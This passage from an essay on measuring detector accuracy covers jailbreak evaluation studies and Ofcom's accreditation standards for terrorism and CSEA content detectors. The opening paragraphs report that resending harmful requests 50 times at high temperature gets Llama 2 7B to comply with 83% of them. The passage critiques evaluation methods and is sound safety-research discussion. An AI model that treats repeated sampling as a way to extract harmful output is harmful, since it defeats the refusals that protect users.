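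The definition has to cover the test items as well as the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, however well the judge performs.

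Researchers also have to state how many responses to each request they count. The original study reported that 31% of the unaltered requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B, an older open model, with one response each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same requests 50 times at a high temperature and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%. The 83% and 88% figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different judges. Still, repetition alone may account for much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness.

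Comparisons over time are safer if the system's style of response has not changed. If error rates are constant, the change in the reported rate equals the change in the true rate multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. For the first system, a fall in the true rate from 10% to 8% would appear as a fall of 1.76 points, which is slightly too small but in the right direction.

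### The UK's minimum standards of accuracy

The British communications regulator, Ofcom, has had to put such ideas into a legal standard. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can order an online service to use "accredited" technology against terrorism content that users share publicly, or against child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content in public or private messages. A product can be accredited only if it meets minimum standards of accuracy, a term the Act does not define. A government minister approves these standards on Ofcom's advice.

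Ofcom's consultation document *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024) explains why the percentage of items classified correctly is not enough to judge a detector. In a set of 5 illegal and 95 harmless items, a detector that finds all five but raises ten false alarms is right 90% of the time, while a detector that flags nothing is right 95% of the time. The labels are also open to dispute, at least for terrorism, because no definition of it is universally accepted. A picture of a weapon may or may not be terrorism content, whereas a sexual abuse image of a child is illegal in itself.

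Ofcom proposed to audit each developer's evidence and asked whether to add independent tests that would run every product on the same data. It considered two ways to set a pass mark for the tests. A minister could prescribe fixed figures, such as 95% of flags correct and 75% of illegal items found, or Ofcom could base the mark on the performance of similar products and raise it as they improved.

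Ofcom argued against fixed figures, partly because 75% of a product's flags may be correct on one dataset and far fewer on another. The right figure also depends on how the product is used, since a service can tolerate more false alarms if moderators check every flag than if software deletes posts automatically. Developers had never tested many of these products under comparable conditions, so nobody had agreed on an acceptable level. A figure chosen without comparable test results could exclude every product or admit poor ones. Some participants in an earlier workshop worried that accommodating specific emerging technologies, instead of focusing on which outcomes are acceptable, could compromise the standards.

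MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that on 8 May 2026 Ofcom recommended the audit alone and rejected mandatory independent testing. The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The published standards do not require any service to scan anything. Ofcom can require a service to use a particular product only if Ofcom or a body it appoints has accredited the product, and Ofcom has concluded that using it on that service is necessary and proportionate.

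Ofcom's May draft, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), divides the audit into four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Each principle has several objectives, and developers answer questions about each objective. An answer earns 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 points otherwise. The points become a score out of 100. A product needs at least 80 on the objective for performance metrics, 40 on every other objective, 60 on each principle and 60 overall.

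An objective with five questions scores exactly 80 if four are fully answered and one fails, and 20 if the evidence on all five is weak. The overall mark adds nothing to the other requirements because it is a weighted average of the four principles, so a product that scores at least 60 on each also averages at least 60.

These scores grade the evidence about a product and do not directly measure its errors. Developers must report the false positive rate and show that the product can detect the content, but the draft sets no maximum false positive rate and no minimum sensitivity. NIST's test for DNA companies has numerical pass marks for sensitivity and accuracy. A product that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and one that wrongly flags 1% could both pass the British audit if their developers had tested and documented them well. On ten million harmless messages, the first would raise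 10,000 false alarms and the second 100,000.

Developers can also use their own test data. In the consultation, the National Crime Agency wrote that testing all technologies on the same data could build trust, and Videntifier, a company that matches images against databases of known material, suggested a standard test database. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) replies that Ofcom would have no straightforward way of knowing whether developers had run such tests honestly. That is a good argument against letting developers run a common test themselves, but it does not apply if the regulator runs the test. Ofcom's stronger objections to independent testing, in the 2024 document, are its cost, its complexity and the risk that developers with commercial secrets would not take part.

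Without shared data, nobody can use the reported figures to rank accredited products. A developer with an easy test set can report better results than a rival with a hard one. The audit does require developers to check outputs against expert human judgment where possible, especially in difficult cases. This is a form of adjudication, but two developers' experts may disagree about what should be detected.

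Other objections concerned users' rights. Several campaign groups and the social media company X wanted accreditation to include an assessment of human rights effects. X also argued that scanning for particular content always compromises end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. Some respondents warned that software often misses context and so flags lawful posts. Ofcom answered that it would consider these matters before ordering a particular service to use a product, because the effects depend on the service. It has also kept open the option of compatibility tests at that stage.

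This division of labour is defensible, since a number of false alarms that is acceptable for public posts may be too high for private messages. But it leaves the decision about which error matters until after accreditation. People who hear that a product meets "minimum standards of accuracy" could easily assume that someone has already made that decision.

### Consensus as a standard

The National Crime Agency also asked for agreement between countries. According to Ofcom, the agency expects online services to want the same technology in every region, and thinks global consistency could encourage them to adopt it. Two child protection charities suggested turning accreditation into a publicly recognised certificate. With a common standard, developers would know what to build and regulators could treat companies alike. Users would benefit too, because detectors currently differ. The two moderation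 services that Fasching and Lelkes compared classified at least about a tenth of the hostile sentences in opposite ways, so people who move between platforms with different detectors cannot easily predict what will be removed.

The main objection is that agreement among most detectors does not settle what a disputed term means. If four of five detectors classify a banner at a demonstration as support for terrorism, this shows how four companies built their software, and a court may judge the banner differently. Google noted in its reply to Ofcom that providers and jurisdictions define both terrorism and CSEA content differently. Ukie, the trade body for the British games industry, asked for requirements that fit the risks of each type of service rather than uniform ones. The argument by Chouldechova and colleagues also supports the objection. If accuracy means agreement with a stated criterion,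 using the detectors' majority vote as that criterion makes the majority right by definition.

Defenders of consensus can answer that a convention can be useful without being true. National measurement laboratories compare their results using a reference value that they only consider close to the truth, and international trade relies on those comparisons. Someone has to draw a line, and it may be better for many organisations to do it publicly than for one company to do it privately. This argument is convincing when having everyone use the same line matters more than exactly where it falls, but it is much weaker when the line decides whether someone is reported to the police, because that person is entitled to know who chose it and why.

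Critics also expect developers to tune their products to match their competitors' typical results. Beal and colleagues warned that makers of DNA screening tools might train them specifically to pass a shared test. Ofcom, however, expected in 2024 that a mark based on competitors' performance would encourage improvement. The effect depends on how the regulator scores products. A developer whose product finds illegal content that every rival misses gains points if products are scored against independent labels, but loses points if they are scored by agreement with one another.

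Organisers can reduce the pressure to conform by hiding the test items and not telling participants in which direction their results differ from the others, as the measurement laboratories do. Moving toward the others is sometimes an improvement, as it was for the DNA tool whose developer harmonised its database, but only labels from outside the group of tools can show this.

The critics' best reply to the argument from predictability is that a clear published definition provides predictability without a vote. They can also point to a drawback of uniformity. Suppose five platforms each use a detector that wrongly removes 10% of lawful posts. If the detectors' errors are unrelated, only one lawful post in 100,000 disappears from all five platforms. If the platforms all adopt the same detector, one in ten does, and its author has nowhere else to publish. Real detectors share some errors, so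 current practice lies between these extremes, but a common detector would push it toward the worse one.

Standardizing the test procedure carries less of this risk than standardizing the verdicts. Companies can agree on test items, formats and which error rates to publish while each applies its own definition. In Britain, Parliament has already tied the definitions of terrorism and CSEA content to lists of criminal offences, so agreement among detectors can help find mistakes but cannot change what is illegal. A platform that bans lawful but hateful posts has no such list and must write its own rule. It can use its rivals' detectors to find posts where its rule differs from theirs, then defend or change the rule.
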